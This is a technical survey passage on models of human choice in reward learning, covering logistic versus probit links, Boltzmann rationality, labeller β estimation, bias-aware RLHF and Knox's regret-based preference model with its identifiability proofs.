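### How the wrong link can change a decision

An agent that uses a learned reward has to weigh gains against losses, so the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter even if every prediction is nearly right. Suppose a person's choices follow the probit link, and the true difference in reward is 1 between a win and a safe result and 2 between the safe result and a loss. The person then prefers the win to the safe result 84.1% of the time, and the safe result to the loss 97.7% of the time.

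A researcher who fits a logistic model to these two rates gets differences of 1.67 and 3.76. The model reproduces both rates exactly and ranks the outcomes correctly, but it makes the larger difference 2.25 times the smaller one instead of twice as large. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, explains why no change of units can correct this. The ratio of logistic to probit differences is about 1.6 for choice rates near 50%, 1.65 at 80%, 1.70 at 88% and 1.80 at 96%, so the logistic fit stretches large differences more than small ones.

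An agent can take the safe result or accept a gamble that ends in the win with probability p and the loss otherwise. With the true scores, the gamble is worth taking if p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2, or p > 66.7%. With the logistic scores, p must exceed 69.3%. An agent trained on the logistic reward therefore refuses a gamble with a 68% chance of winning, although the person whose labels it learned from would be better off accepting.

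More data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the researcher adds an equal number of labels that compare the win directly with the loss. People choose the loss in only 0.13% of these comparisons, while the first fit predicted 0.44%. Refitting therefore widens the total gap, mostly by widening the larger of the two steps, and the agent now requires a 69.7% chance of winning.

The opposite mistake, fitting a probit model to logistic choices, makes the agent too willing to gamble. If the true differences are 1 and 2 under the logistic link, a probit fit estimates them as 0.62 and 1.18, and the agent accepts any gamble with a winning chance above 65.7%.

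These errors affect only a narrow band of gambles, but the band widens as the choices become more one-sided. If the true probit difference between the safe result and the loss is 4, the agent should accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning, but with the logistic reward it accepts only at 86%. Estimating such an extreme choice rate would take a very large dataset, however, because people would prefer the loss in only about 3 of every 100,000 comparisons.

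### When a wrong link does no harm

The error often disappears if the score is a weighted sum of features. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) uses logistic and probit models to predict a crab's sex from measurements of its body. For four of the measurements, the logistic weights are −6.18, −19.96, 9.66 and 2.89, and the probit weights are −3.56, −11.48, 5.54 and 1.67. Each logistic weight is about 1.74 times its probit counterpart, so the relative importance of the measurements is almost the same in both models. The paper concludes that the two models are structurally equivalent, but this is too strong as a general claim because the gamble is a counterexample.

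Li and Duan proved in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) when the weights come out right. They assume that the outcome depends on the features only through one weighted sum, but the true link can be anything. With enough data, a fit that uses the wrong link still recovers the weights up to a common factor, provided that three conditions hold:

1. The loss for each observation is a convex function of the score, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight. Both the logistic and the probit loss satisfy this.
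2. The average loss has a proper minimum. It has none if some set of weights predicts every label correctly, because larger and larger weights would then keep reducing the loss.
3. Among cases with the same true score, the average of any other weighted sum of the features must be a linear function of that score.

For comparison labels, the features are the differences between the two options, and the third condition concerns which pairs people see. Suppose the options are written answers that differ in accuracy and brevity. The condition then requires the average difference in accuracy to be twice as large among pairs with a true score difference of 2 as among pairs with a difference of 1. This holds, for example, if the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution.

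The comparisons behind the gamble violate this condition. If we treat the step from safe to win and the step from loss to safe as two features, every pair with a score difference of 1 involves only the step from safe to win, and every pair with a difference of 2 involves only the step from loss to safe. The average contribution of the step from safe to win therefore falls from 1 to 0 as the score difference doubles.

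When the conditions hold, the common factor does not change which policy is best. Li and Duan show that the standard tests of whether a feature matters also remain valid in large samples, after a suitable rescaling, if the features have an elliptically symmetric distribution, a family that includes the joint normal.

A researcher who doubts the third condition can estimate the link along with the weights. One way is to fit an ordinary logistic model, plot the observed choice rates against the fitted score differences, and draw a smooth curve through them. The researcher then refits the weights with this curve as the link, redraws the curve using the new weights, and repeats.

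Another remedy is to ask about different pairs. Suppose there are further outcomes between the loss and the win, spaced 0.5 apart in true score, and people compare only neighbouring outcomes. For each pair, they then choose the better outcome 69% of the time. Any link the researcher assumes therefore gives every step the same size, so the four steps from the loss to the safe result cover twice the distance of the two steps from the safe result to the win. An agent trained on these scores accepts the gamble when the chance of winning is 68%.

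## 2000s to 2026: the logistic curve read as noisy rationality

In Thurstone's model and in Bradley and Terry's, an option's score summarises how people respond to it and need not be anything they are trying to obtain. In the 2000s, researchers who wanted computers to work out people's goals began to read the logistic curve as the behaviour of someone who pursues a reward but sometimes picks the worse option. This assumption is now called Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same exponential form.

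### From expert actions to comparison labels

The reading comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine-learning algorithms for it in 2000. Early methods looked for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal, which is awkward when the person being observed makes mistakes. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes by assuming that an expert in state s chooses action a with a probability proportional to

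e^(β Q*(s, a))

The parameter β, which Ramachandran and Amir wrote as α, expresses how confident the researcher is that the expert chooses well. They offered no psychological evidence for the exponential, but wrote that it satisfied their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". Every action in a state shares the same V*, so replacing Q* with the optimal advantage A* would leave the probabilities unchanged. For single actions, the score behind the 2022 regret proposal was therefore already in use.

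Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole routes instead of single actions. They fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 trips. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for a model of separate actions and 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route.

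The route model and the action model differ in what they count as an option. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. The route model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that doesn't share its first turn gets half. Comparison labels avoid this ambiguity because the labeller sees only two options.

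In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the exponential rule to comparison labels, with β set to 1. In their model, the labeller adds up only the rewards inside each clip, whereas the expert in the 2007 model weighs everything that will follow from an action. They note that summing without a discount factor amounts to assuming that the labeller doesn't care when in the clip things happen.

Their 10% chance of a random answer adds errors that adjusting β cannot reproduce. The predicted rate of choosing the higher-reward option becomes 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + e^-d), which is 90.7% at a reward difference d of 3 and 94.8% at a difference of 6. A plain logistic curve with β = 0.76 also gives 90.7% at a difference of 3, but it gives 99.0% at 6, because the Boltzmann model predicts almost no mistakes when the reward difference is large enough.

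### A derivation from how well people do on average

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a better reason than ease of use for modelling human judgement with the logistic curve. It starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited abilities settle for a satisfactory option instead of finding the best one. It expresses this idea by assuming that a person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by an amount ε.

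Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall. Suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the person's expected reward is 1.575. They might choose the best option 79% of the time, the worst 21% and the middle one never, or they might choose the best 66.5% of the time, the middle one 24.5% and the worst 9%. The first pattern includes an aversion to the middle option that nothing in the assumption supports. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the assumption, so that the model contains no further claims about the person.

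Formally, the problem is to choose the probabilities p_i that maximise the entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, while Σ p_i r_i equals the best reward minus ε and the probabilities sum to one. Give the constraint on reward a multiplier β and the constraint on the sum a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero gives

−ln p_i − 1 + β r_i + λ = 0, so p_i = e^(β r_i) × e^(λ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each option's probability is therefore proportional to e^(β r_i), which is the Boltzmann rule. β takes whatever value produces the assumed shortfall. In the example, β is 1 and the rule gives the 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% above. A person who never errs has an infinite β, one who chooses at random has a β of zero, and one who tends to pick the worse options has a negative β.

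For a single comparison label, however, maximising entropy has no effect, because the expected loss already fixes the choice probabilities. If one option is better by D, the person loses D whenever they choose the other, so an expected loss of ε means they choose wrongly with probability ε/D. If ε were the same for every pair, the link would be 1 − ε/D, which is not a logistic curve.

The logistic link follows if we fix the labeller's average loss over all pairs and maximise the average entropy of the answers. The same calculation then gives one β for every pair, and the labeller chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)). For example, suppose half the pairs have a reward difference D of 1, the other half have a difference of 3, and the average loss is 0.206. The logistic link then has β = 1 and puts more of the loss on the close pairs, where the labeller errs 27% of the time,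 compared with 4.7% for the others. Requiring a loss of 0.206 on each kind of pair would give error rates of 21% and 6.9%, and a different β for each kind.

Jeon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. A satisficer in Simon's sense accepts any option above a threshold, and so has no reason to favour the better of two acceptable options, however large the difference. The only part of Simon's theory that their derivation keeps is the average shortfall. A researcher who knows only that average can use the derivation to decide what to assume, but it is not evidence that people follow the Boltzmann model.

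### A derivation from the cost of thinking

In a rival account, people choose imperfectly because choosing well takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a decision as a move away from a starting tendency. Before thinking, the person would choose option i with probability q_i. Thinking changes this to p_i, at a cost of

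(1/β) × Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The logarithm follows from three requirements. The cost of narrowing the possibilities to a set must depend only on that set's probability, be higher for less probable sets, and add up over successive steps. Probabilities multiply over successive steps, and only a logarithm turns those products into sums. The person then maximises expected reward minus cost, which makes p_i proportional to q_i e^(β r_i).

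Suppose two options differ in reward by 1, β = 1, and the person has no initial preference. Thinking until the chance of choosing the better option reaches 73% raises the expected reward by 0.23 and carries a penalty of 0.11, for a net gain of 0.12. Continuing to 90% would raise the expected reward by 0.40 but increase the penalty to 0.37, leaving a net gain of 0.03. The net gain is largest at 73%, the probability given by the logistic link. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) presents the same trade-off with a limit instead of a penalty, so that the person does as well as possible within a fixed capacity for processing information.

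When the starting tendency is even, this account predicts the same choice probabilities as the maximum-entropy one, so labels cannot be used to distinguish them. However, β now measures how easy thinking is, which gives a reason to expect it to rise if labellers have more time or better tools. Unlike the bare curve, this account also allows for an uneven starting tendency. If a labeller leans towards the left-hand option with a probability of 60% before reading anything, this adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the log odds of choosing it in every comparison.

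### What the reading adds and what it assumes

Once β describes a person, researchers can estimate it, compare it between people and study what changes it. The reading also covers feedback that doesn't look like a comparison. Jeon and colleagues treat ten kinds of feedback, from demonstrations to spoken instructions, as choices from a set of options that may be only implied. For example, someone who switches off a robot has in effect compared a segment in which the robot carries out its plan with one in which it stops and stays where it is. A program can multiply the probabilities of all these choices and fit a single reward function, with a separate β for each kind of feedback.

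The Boltzmann model assumes that a labeller's error rate depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Two pairs with the same difference must therefore produce the same error rate, whether the worse option has a spelling mistake on the first line or a flawed assumption buried in a calculation. For any positive β, a larger difference must produce fewer errors, and the better option must win a majority of the labels.

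These assumptions break down when a difference is important but hard to see. Suppose two equally fluent answers recommend a medicine, but one misplaces the decimal point in the dose. The true reward difference is 5. One labeller in five notices the error and picks the correct answer, and the rest choose at random, so the correct answer wins 60% of the time. In another pair, the answers differ only in tone, everyone notices the difference, and the true reward difference is 0.41. With β = 1, the friendlier answer also wins 60% of the time.

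A program that fits the logistic link to these labels gives both differences a value of 0.41. An agent trained on these values would accept a tenfold overdose in exchange for slightly more than one improvement in tone. No single β prevents this, because the β of 0.08 that reproduces the 60% for a difference of 5 predicts 50.8% for the pair that differs in tone. The 2017 model, which allows for random answers, doesn't explain the labels either, since it predicts 94% for a difference of 5.

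*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls the two cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Boltzmann model treats every near-even split as "hard because close".

### What happens when β is wrong

An even simpler worry is that researchers use the wrong β throughout. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this in a ten-by-ten grid where the reward depended on which of four colours a tile was. They simulated Boltzmann-rational labellers with various values of β. A program then inferred an unknown reward function from five of a labeller's answers, assuming that β was 1, its true value, or a value estimated beforehand. The estimate came from the labeller's answers to five questions about each of four known reward functions.

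The estimated β was accurate, with an average error of 0.06 for comparisons, and worked about as well as the true β. When the labels were very noisy, fixing β at 1 instead made the agent lose much more reward. Assuming too high a β did far more harm than assuming too low a β.

Their explanation is that the program reacts more strongly to a mistake when it assumes a higher β. Suppose the true reward function makes the first segment better by 2, a rival function makes the second better by 2, and the labeller picks the second by mistake. This label favours the rival by a factor of e^(2β), which is 1.5 if the program assumes a β of 0.2, 7.4 if it assumes 1, and 22,000 if it assumes 5. At an assumed β of 5, one mistake among only five labels can nearly rule out the true reward function. Assuming a low β is safer even if the labeller never errs, since the true reward function still fits the answers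 as well as any other and the program merely assigns it a lower probability.

This result depends on all the candidate reward functions having the same overall size, which meant the program could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. A neural network fitted to plenty of comparison labels can usually compensate in this way.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated noisy labellers who gave less weight to rewards later in a segment, a bias that breaks the assumption that labellers weight all rewards equally. Estimating β still improved the learned reward substantially when the bias was moderate. With a stronger bias, even a program given the exact form of the bias could not recover the reward well.

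There is little evidence from real people. Seven volunteers each answered five comparisons for each of five known reward functions, and the researchers estimated β for each function from the answers about the other four. For comparisons, using the estimate did no harm but helped little, because the volunteers chose almost perfectly, so the study provides little evidence about comparisons that people find difficult. The method also requires people to judge by a given reward function, which is hard to arrange when they are asked which of two essays they like better.

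### A separate β for each label

Cognitive biases are a more serious problem than noise, since they can make most labellers prefer the worse option. For example, after reading about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, most people rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller. The Boltzmann model cannot predict a majority for the wrong answer with any positive β.

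*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each label its own β. A language model judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))), which is near 1 when D is well below the threshold θ and near 0 when D is well above it. The constant k sets how abruptly β drops.

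They tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, where each question had one correct and one biased answer. The labels were simulated, and in the main test the biased answer won three times out of four. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and measured how often the language model answered 2,900 new questions correctly. Before this training, it answered 42.4% of them correctly.

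| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than fixing it at 1, and neither did using a random β for each label. Both results are expected because a β shared by all labels only rescales the reward, and a random β is unrelated to which labels are wrong.

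The judge's β determines how much each label counts. When the model scores both answers equally, a label's effect on the scores is proportional to its β. Three biased labels with a β of 0.2 each have a combined weight of 0.6, so one correct label with a β of 0.9 outweighs them. When biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct answer scores higher if its labels have more than three times the β of the others.

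In this experiment β represents the judge's assessment of which labels to believe and has little to do with how carefully anyone chose. The results therefore depend closely on the judge's ability. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model. For the four biases on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find out where the judge's verdicts needed reversing. They compared the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so one cannot tell how much the simulated human labels contributed.

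### Attention that differs between pairs

Xing works out what a standard learner recovers when β varies and nobody corrects for it. The model is a version of the cost-of-thinking account in which the cost of finding out which option is better depends on the pair. The log odds of choosing the first option are

η + β × (true difference in reward)

where both β, the attention that the pair receives, and η, a default leaning towards one option, can differ from pair to pair.

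If every pair has the same β and no default, the standard learner recovers the true reward up to scale. Some defaults cause errors that are undetectable from the data. For instance, if labellers always lean towards concise answers by the same amount, the learner fits the labels perfectly but treats concision as part of the reward.

When β differs between pairs, usually no reward function fits the choice rates exactly. A set of scores can reproduce them only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of options, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If they don't, the learner still settles on some set of scores. Xing proves that when choices are close to even, the differences between these scores are the least-squares fit to the observed log odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

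The compromise can put the options in the wrong order. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. A's advantage is accuracy, which takes work to check, while B is polished and C is visibly sloppy. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority prefers the better option in every pair. But with equal numbers of labels for each pair, the logistic fit gives A a score of 0.98, B a score of 1.11 and C a score of 0. B scores higher than A because people prefer it to C so often, and an agent trained on these scores would produce B.

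More labels in the same proportions would only confirm the error. A would rank first again if researchers asked about A and B one and a half times as often as about each of the other pairs, so the learned ranking depends on how often they ask about each pair. A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. Xing proves that if defaults are unrestricted, any reward function can account for any set of choice rates. If there are no defaults, every reward function that agrees with the majority on each pair can do so.

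Low attention also makes labels less informative. To tell which of two options is better with at most a 5% risk of error, a researcher needs at least 4 labels if β times the true difference is 1, and at least 324 if it is 0.1. Attention that is ten times weaker requires about a hundred times as many labels.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covered 15,001 votes, excluding ties, on 74 pairs of models. If a single score per model explained the votes, sampling noise alone would put about 2.5% of the variation in the log odds into loops that no scores can reproduce. The observed share was 4.2%, which would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The effect is tiny, adding about 0.0009 to the cross-entropy loss per label after a rough correction for noise. It also has other possible causes,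 since the votes pool many people and prompts. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to the edge of significance.

The evidence that β varies between people is firmer. In an older experiment that Xing reanalyses, 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true differences, so β could be measured directly, and it ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Pooling labels from people with different β distorts the inferred gaps, even if each person follows the logistic link exactly. If half the labels come from each end of this range, people choose the better option 77% of the time at a difference of 1 and 85% at a difference of 2. A logistic fit to these rates would make the second gap only 1.4 times the first.

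In the same data, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times contain information about the size of a difference that a single label lacks. Xing recommends that annotation platforms record them. But the participants could see both bars in full, and response times may not separate close pairs from differences that a labeller misses. A labeller who never notices the misplaced decimal point has no reason to answer faster than if the two doses were the same.

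## 2022: the proposal that people judge by regret

Adjusting β changes how reliably the model predicts people will pick the option with the higher score, but people may be judging by a different score. In June 2022 Knox and colleagues argued for a model in which people judge a segment by how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour, rather than by the sum of its rewards. They call this shortfall regret, meaning a quantity computed from rewards rather than a feeling.

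### Equal rewards, different behaviour

Their opening example uses the kind of grid world described earlier, where every step has a reward of −1. In one segment an agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

The optimal advantages do differ. In slides for a later paper, Knox, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, put them at 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. Regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the agent that approaches the goal and 4 for the agent that retreats. The regret model puts the difference into the usual logistic link:

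P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of 2 − regret of 1))

With a difference of 4, it predicts that people prefer the approaching agent 98% of the time. In *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) told an audience that people strongly tend to prefer this agent.

In another example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. If a scrape has a reward of −2 and a crash has a reward of −10, the partial return is 0 for the first segment and −2 for the second, so the partial-return model predicts that people prefer the imminent crash 88% of the time. But the escape has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best result available, while driving at the wall has a regret of 10. The regret model therefore predicts that almost everyone prefers the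 escape.

In chess, for example, if the only reward comes at the end of the game, a blunder before then has the same partial return as a brilliant move.

### Deriving regret

Suppose first that each action has only one possible result. Before a step, the agent can expect a future reward of V*(s) if it acts as well as possible. After the step, it has collected the reward r and can expect V*(s′) from its new state s′. The step has therefore lost

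V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

When these losses are added up over a segment, the value of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

An agent that starts three steps from the goal and retreats two steps has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5), or 4. In tasks like this, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The formula includes the value of the first state so that an agent isn't blamed for a bad starting position, such as that of the car already on course for a crash.

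The formula needs a correction when results are partly random. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of paying 100. Buying one loses 1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy, which is worth 0. The formula gives a regret of 2 to a buyer who loses and −98 to a buyer who wins, so the winner's decision looks better than the best one.

Knox and colleagues correct this by removing luck. The luck in a step is what it brought minus what the action was worth on average, or [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a). For the winner this is 98 − (−1) = 99, and for the loser it is −2 − (−1) = −1. Adding the luck to the earlier figures gives both buyers a regret of 1. In general,

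V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) = −A*(s, a)

The sum of these terms is the regret used in the model. It depends on the agent's decisions, not on how they turned out.

The regret model makes the same predictions as the partial return model if actions have deterministic results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The starting values then cancel and the value of the final state is zero, so the comparison depends only on the partial returns.

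### What the model assumes about people

The regret model still assumes that errors follow the logistic link. It also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which *SP3O* identifies as its main assumption. A labeller must in effect know the optimal advantage of every action, and so what each action would lead to. This is plausible for a small grid, but a beginner at chess can't see that a quiet move loses the game twenty moves later, although the regret model treats that move as an obvious mistake.

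Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption holds less well where people have less expertise. They compare it to the common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that people can demonstrate nearly optimal behaviour. Theirs is arguably milder, because recognising good behaviour is often easier than producing it. It still does not account for labellers with mistaken beliefs about the task. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses this by replacing optimal values with the labeller's own estimates.

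The proposal also assumes that people prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome. Psychology experiments provide evidence against this. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with how each had turned out. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated decisions more favourably when the outcome was good. Aiyer and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found the same bias in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023).

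Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the question is asked. For labellers who judge by outcomes, they suggest using the regret formula without the correction for luck. This version still includes the values of the first and last states, but it gives full credit for a winning lottery ticket. Their human labels come from a task without randomness, where the two formulas agree, so they cannot show which formula people follow.

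### Why regret labels reveal the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues also asked what a learner could infer if people did judge by regret. They call a choice model identifiable if unlimited labels on every pair of segments of a given length always lead the learner to a reward function and discount factor with the right optimal policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable under any link where people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. This includes the logistic and probit links, as well as a labeller who never makes an error.

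The proof has four steps:

1. With unlimited labels, a reward function has the lowest possible loss only if it predicts the right choice rate for every pair. The true reward function does this, so a learned reward function with the lowest loss must do it too.
2. Whether each rate is above, below or exactly 50% determines a ranking of all the segments by regret. The learned and true reward functions therefore produce the same ranking.
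3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore the optimal ones under both reward functions.
4. Every optimal action appears in some segment at the top, because the agent can take that action and then continue optimally. No other action appears there. Both reward functions therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies.

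Partial return has no equivalent of the zero in step 3. The segments with the highest partial return come from the most rewarding parts of a task, and they don't show an agent how to act elsewhere.

The theorem covers many links, but the learner has to assume the one that people follow. If it assumes the wrong link, there may be no reward function that predicts every choice rate correctly, in which case step 1 fails.

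### Noiseless labels and the risky action

Knox and colleagues then give three cases in which partial return is not identifiable. One concerns labellers who never make errors. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a risky action that has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the win pays only 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. Labellers would prefer these segments:

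| Pair | Partial return, win pays 11 | Partial return, win pays 9 | Regret, win pays 11 | Regret, win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or safe | Win | Win | Win | Safe |
| Safe or loss | Safe | Safe | Loss | Safe |
| Win or loss | Win | Win | Tie | Tie |

Under partial return, the labels are the same in both versions, so no learner could work out from them which action is better. Under regret, the labels change with the best action. But when the win pays 11, a labeller who judges by regret must prefer a segment that lost 10 to one that lost nothing, because taking the gamble was the right decision. People with an outcome bias may well not share that preference. So in this example, the theoretical advantage of regret depends on its least plausible assumption about people.

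The problem can also arise without randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a building through a door, for a reward of −4, or take a corridor that leads out in two steps. If each corridor step has a reward of −1, the corridor is better because its total is −2. If each step has a reward of −3, the total is −6 and the door is better. A labeller who compares single steps by partial return prefers a corridor step to the door in both cases, since −1 and −3 are both greater than −4. Knox and colleagues show how to build such an example for any fixed segment length.

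### What errors reveal about magnitudes

Labels with logistic errors would settle which action is better, because one can infer the sizes of the gaps in reward from the error rates, as Skalse and colleagues had shown three months earlier. In the gamble that pays 11, labellers with β = 1 choose safe over the win 17 times in a million and the loss over safe 45 times in a million. The first error is rarer, so the gap between the win and safe is larger and the gamble is worth taking. If the win pays 9, labellers choose safe over it 123 times in a million, which is more often than they choose the loss over safe, so the gamble is not worth taking.

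These errors are so rare that it would take roughly 200,000 labels on each pair to tell, with a 5% risk of being wrong, that the gap is larger for a win of 11. About 3,000 labels on each pair would be enough with less careful labellers (β = 0.1), who choose the win over the safe option 75.0% of the time and the safe option over the loss 73.1% of the time.

Knox and colleagues call relying on errors of exactly this form "an undesirable crutch". Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise. Gaps of 11 and 10 are close enough that a wrong link could easily reverse their order if the labels came from different kinds of pairs. Still, the objection applies to partial return with noiseless labels, and nearly every system that learns from people has to deal with noisy labels.

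Labellers' errors help only if the learner fits scores to the choice rates. A method that just counts which policy wins more comparisons can still pick the worse one. *Sign-SZPO* gives an example in which one policy always earns 1. A rival policy earns 2 with probability ε and otherwise takes a gamble with a 20% chance of 5 and an 80% chance of nothing. The rival is better for any ε above zero, because it earns 1 + ε on average. But if labellers compare one outcome from each policy by partial return, the rival wins a majority only when ε is above 0.375 without errors, or above 0.277 with logistic errors. If they judged by regret, it would win a majority for any ε above zero, because earning 2 is the optimal choice and the other two actions fall short of it by the same amount.

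Another solution is to ask people about the gamble itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over whole episodes) determine the reward well enough to find the best policy. Someone who prefers an even chance of 11 or −10 to a certain 0 directly shows that the gamble is worthwhile. Knox and colleagues point out that regret labels contain similar information, because a labeller who judges the decision judges all of its possible outcomes.

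Comparisons of complete episodes can also be enough to find the best policy even if people don't judge by regret. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses the result of Skalse and colleagues to show that, with logistic errors, these comparisons determine the return of every possible episode up to a shared constant. Those returns identify the best policy if labellers can see everything that happens.

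### Episodes of different lengths and unknown discounting

The two other cases arise even with logistic errors. In one, labels on equal-length segments leave a constant in the reward undetermined, such as the extra 2 per step that makes the grid-world agent avoid the goal. Under the regret model, adding this constant would change the predicted choices. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earns 1 per step loses nothing by walking in either direction, as long as it stays out of the goal. Both segments in the opening example would then have zero regret, so the model would predict that labellers choose the approaching agent 50% of the time, while labellers who judge by regret choose it 98% of the time.

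Fixing the reward at zero after an episode ends, and including segments that end early, partly remedies the problem with partial return. These segments then count as shorter, so a constant added to the reward no longer cancels out. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that adding pairs chosen to address the problem made partial return produce near-optimal behaviour more often in all its datasets.

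Fixing the reward at zero adds an assumption about what people think happens after the task ends. Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption in their more favourable result for partial return. Knox and colleagues note that a labeller may value finishing early because it frees the agent for other work.

The remaining case is one-step segments with an unknown discount factor. Suppose action A earns 1 now and action B earns 2 one step later, so B is better only if γ is above 0.5. A one-step segment contains only the immediate reward, so partial return predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time whatever γ is. Regret predicts that they prefer B 69% of the time if γ is 0.9, and A 60% of the time if γ is 0.3. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learner already knows γ. That is reasonable when an engineer sets γ as part of the task, but nobody can observe how much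 a labeller discounts future reward.

### What regret labels leave open

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still credits the regret model with better identifiability than partial return. This is true of the optimal policies in the task where people gave the labels, but not of the reward function itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that even exact knowledge of every optimal advantage does not determine the reward function, because the rewards for an action's possible outcomes can vary as long as their average stays the same.

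In the gamble that pays 11, for instance, regret labels would be the same if the reward were −10 for winning and 11 for losing, because the risky action would still be worth 0.5 and labellers who ignore luck never indicate which outcome they prefer. An agent trained on the swapped reward acts optimally until the odds change. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 8.9, but the agent values it at −7.9 and refuses it. Labels based on partial return would have shown that people prefer winning.

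Knowing the optimal policies is also not enough for an agent that cannot follow any of them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this point about language models. Two people may agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. If a model can improve its medical answers only by making its poetry worse, labels that just rank the answers to each prompt cannot show which compromise a person wants. The proof for regret doesn't help here, because it uses the ranking of segments to find behaviour that is optimal everywhere and doesn't measure how bad each mistake is.

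### Fitting a reward function with successor features

Regret is also harder to compute than partial return. Computing a segment's partial return only requires adding up the rewards that the current reward function assigns. Computing regret requires V* and Q*, which depend on the best behaviour under that reward function. Each small adjustment during fitting can change the best behaviour, so the program would have to solve the whole task again each time. In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox calls this the main downside of the regret model.

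Knox and colleagues avoid most of this work with successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The method requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as steps taken, coins collected and goals reached. A policy's successor features are the expected total of each feature when following that policy from a given state. Multiplying these totals by the weights and adding the results gives the policy's value from that state, so a program can calculate the totals once and reuse them for any weights.

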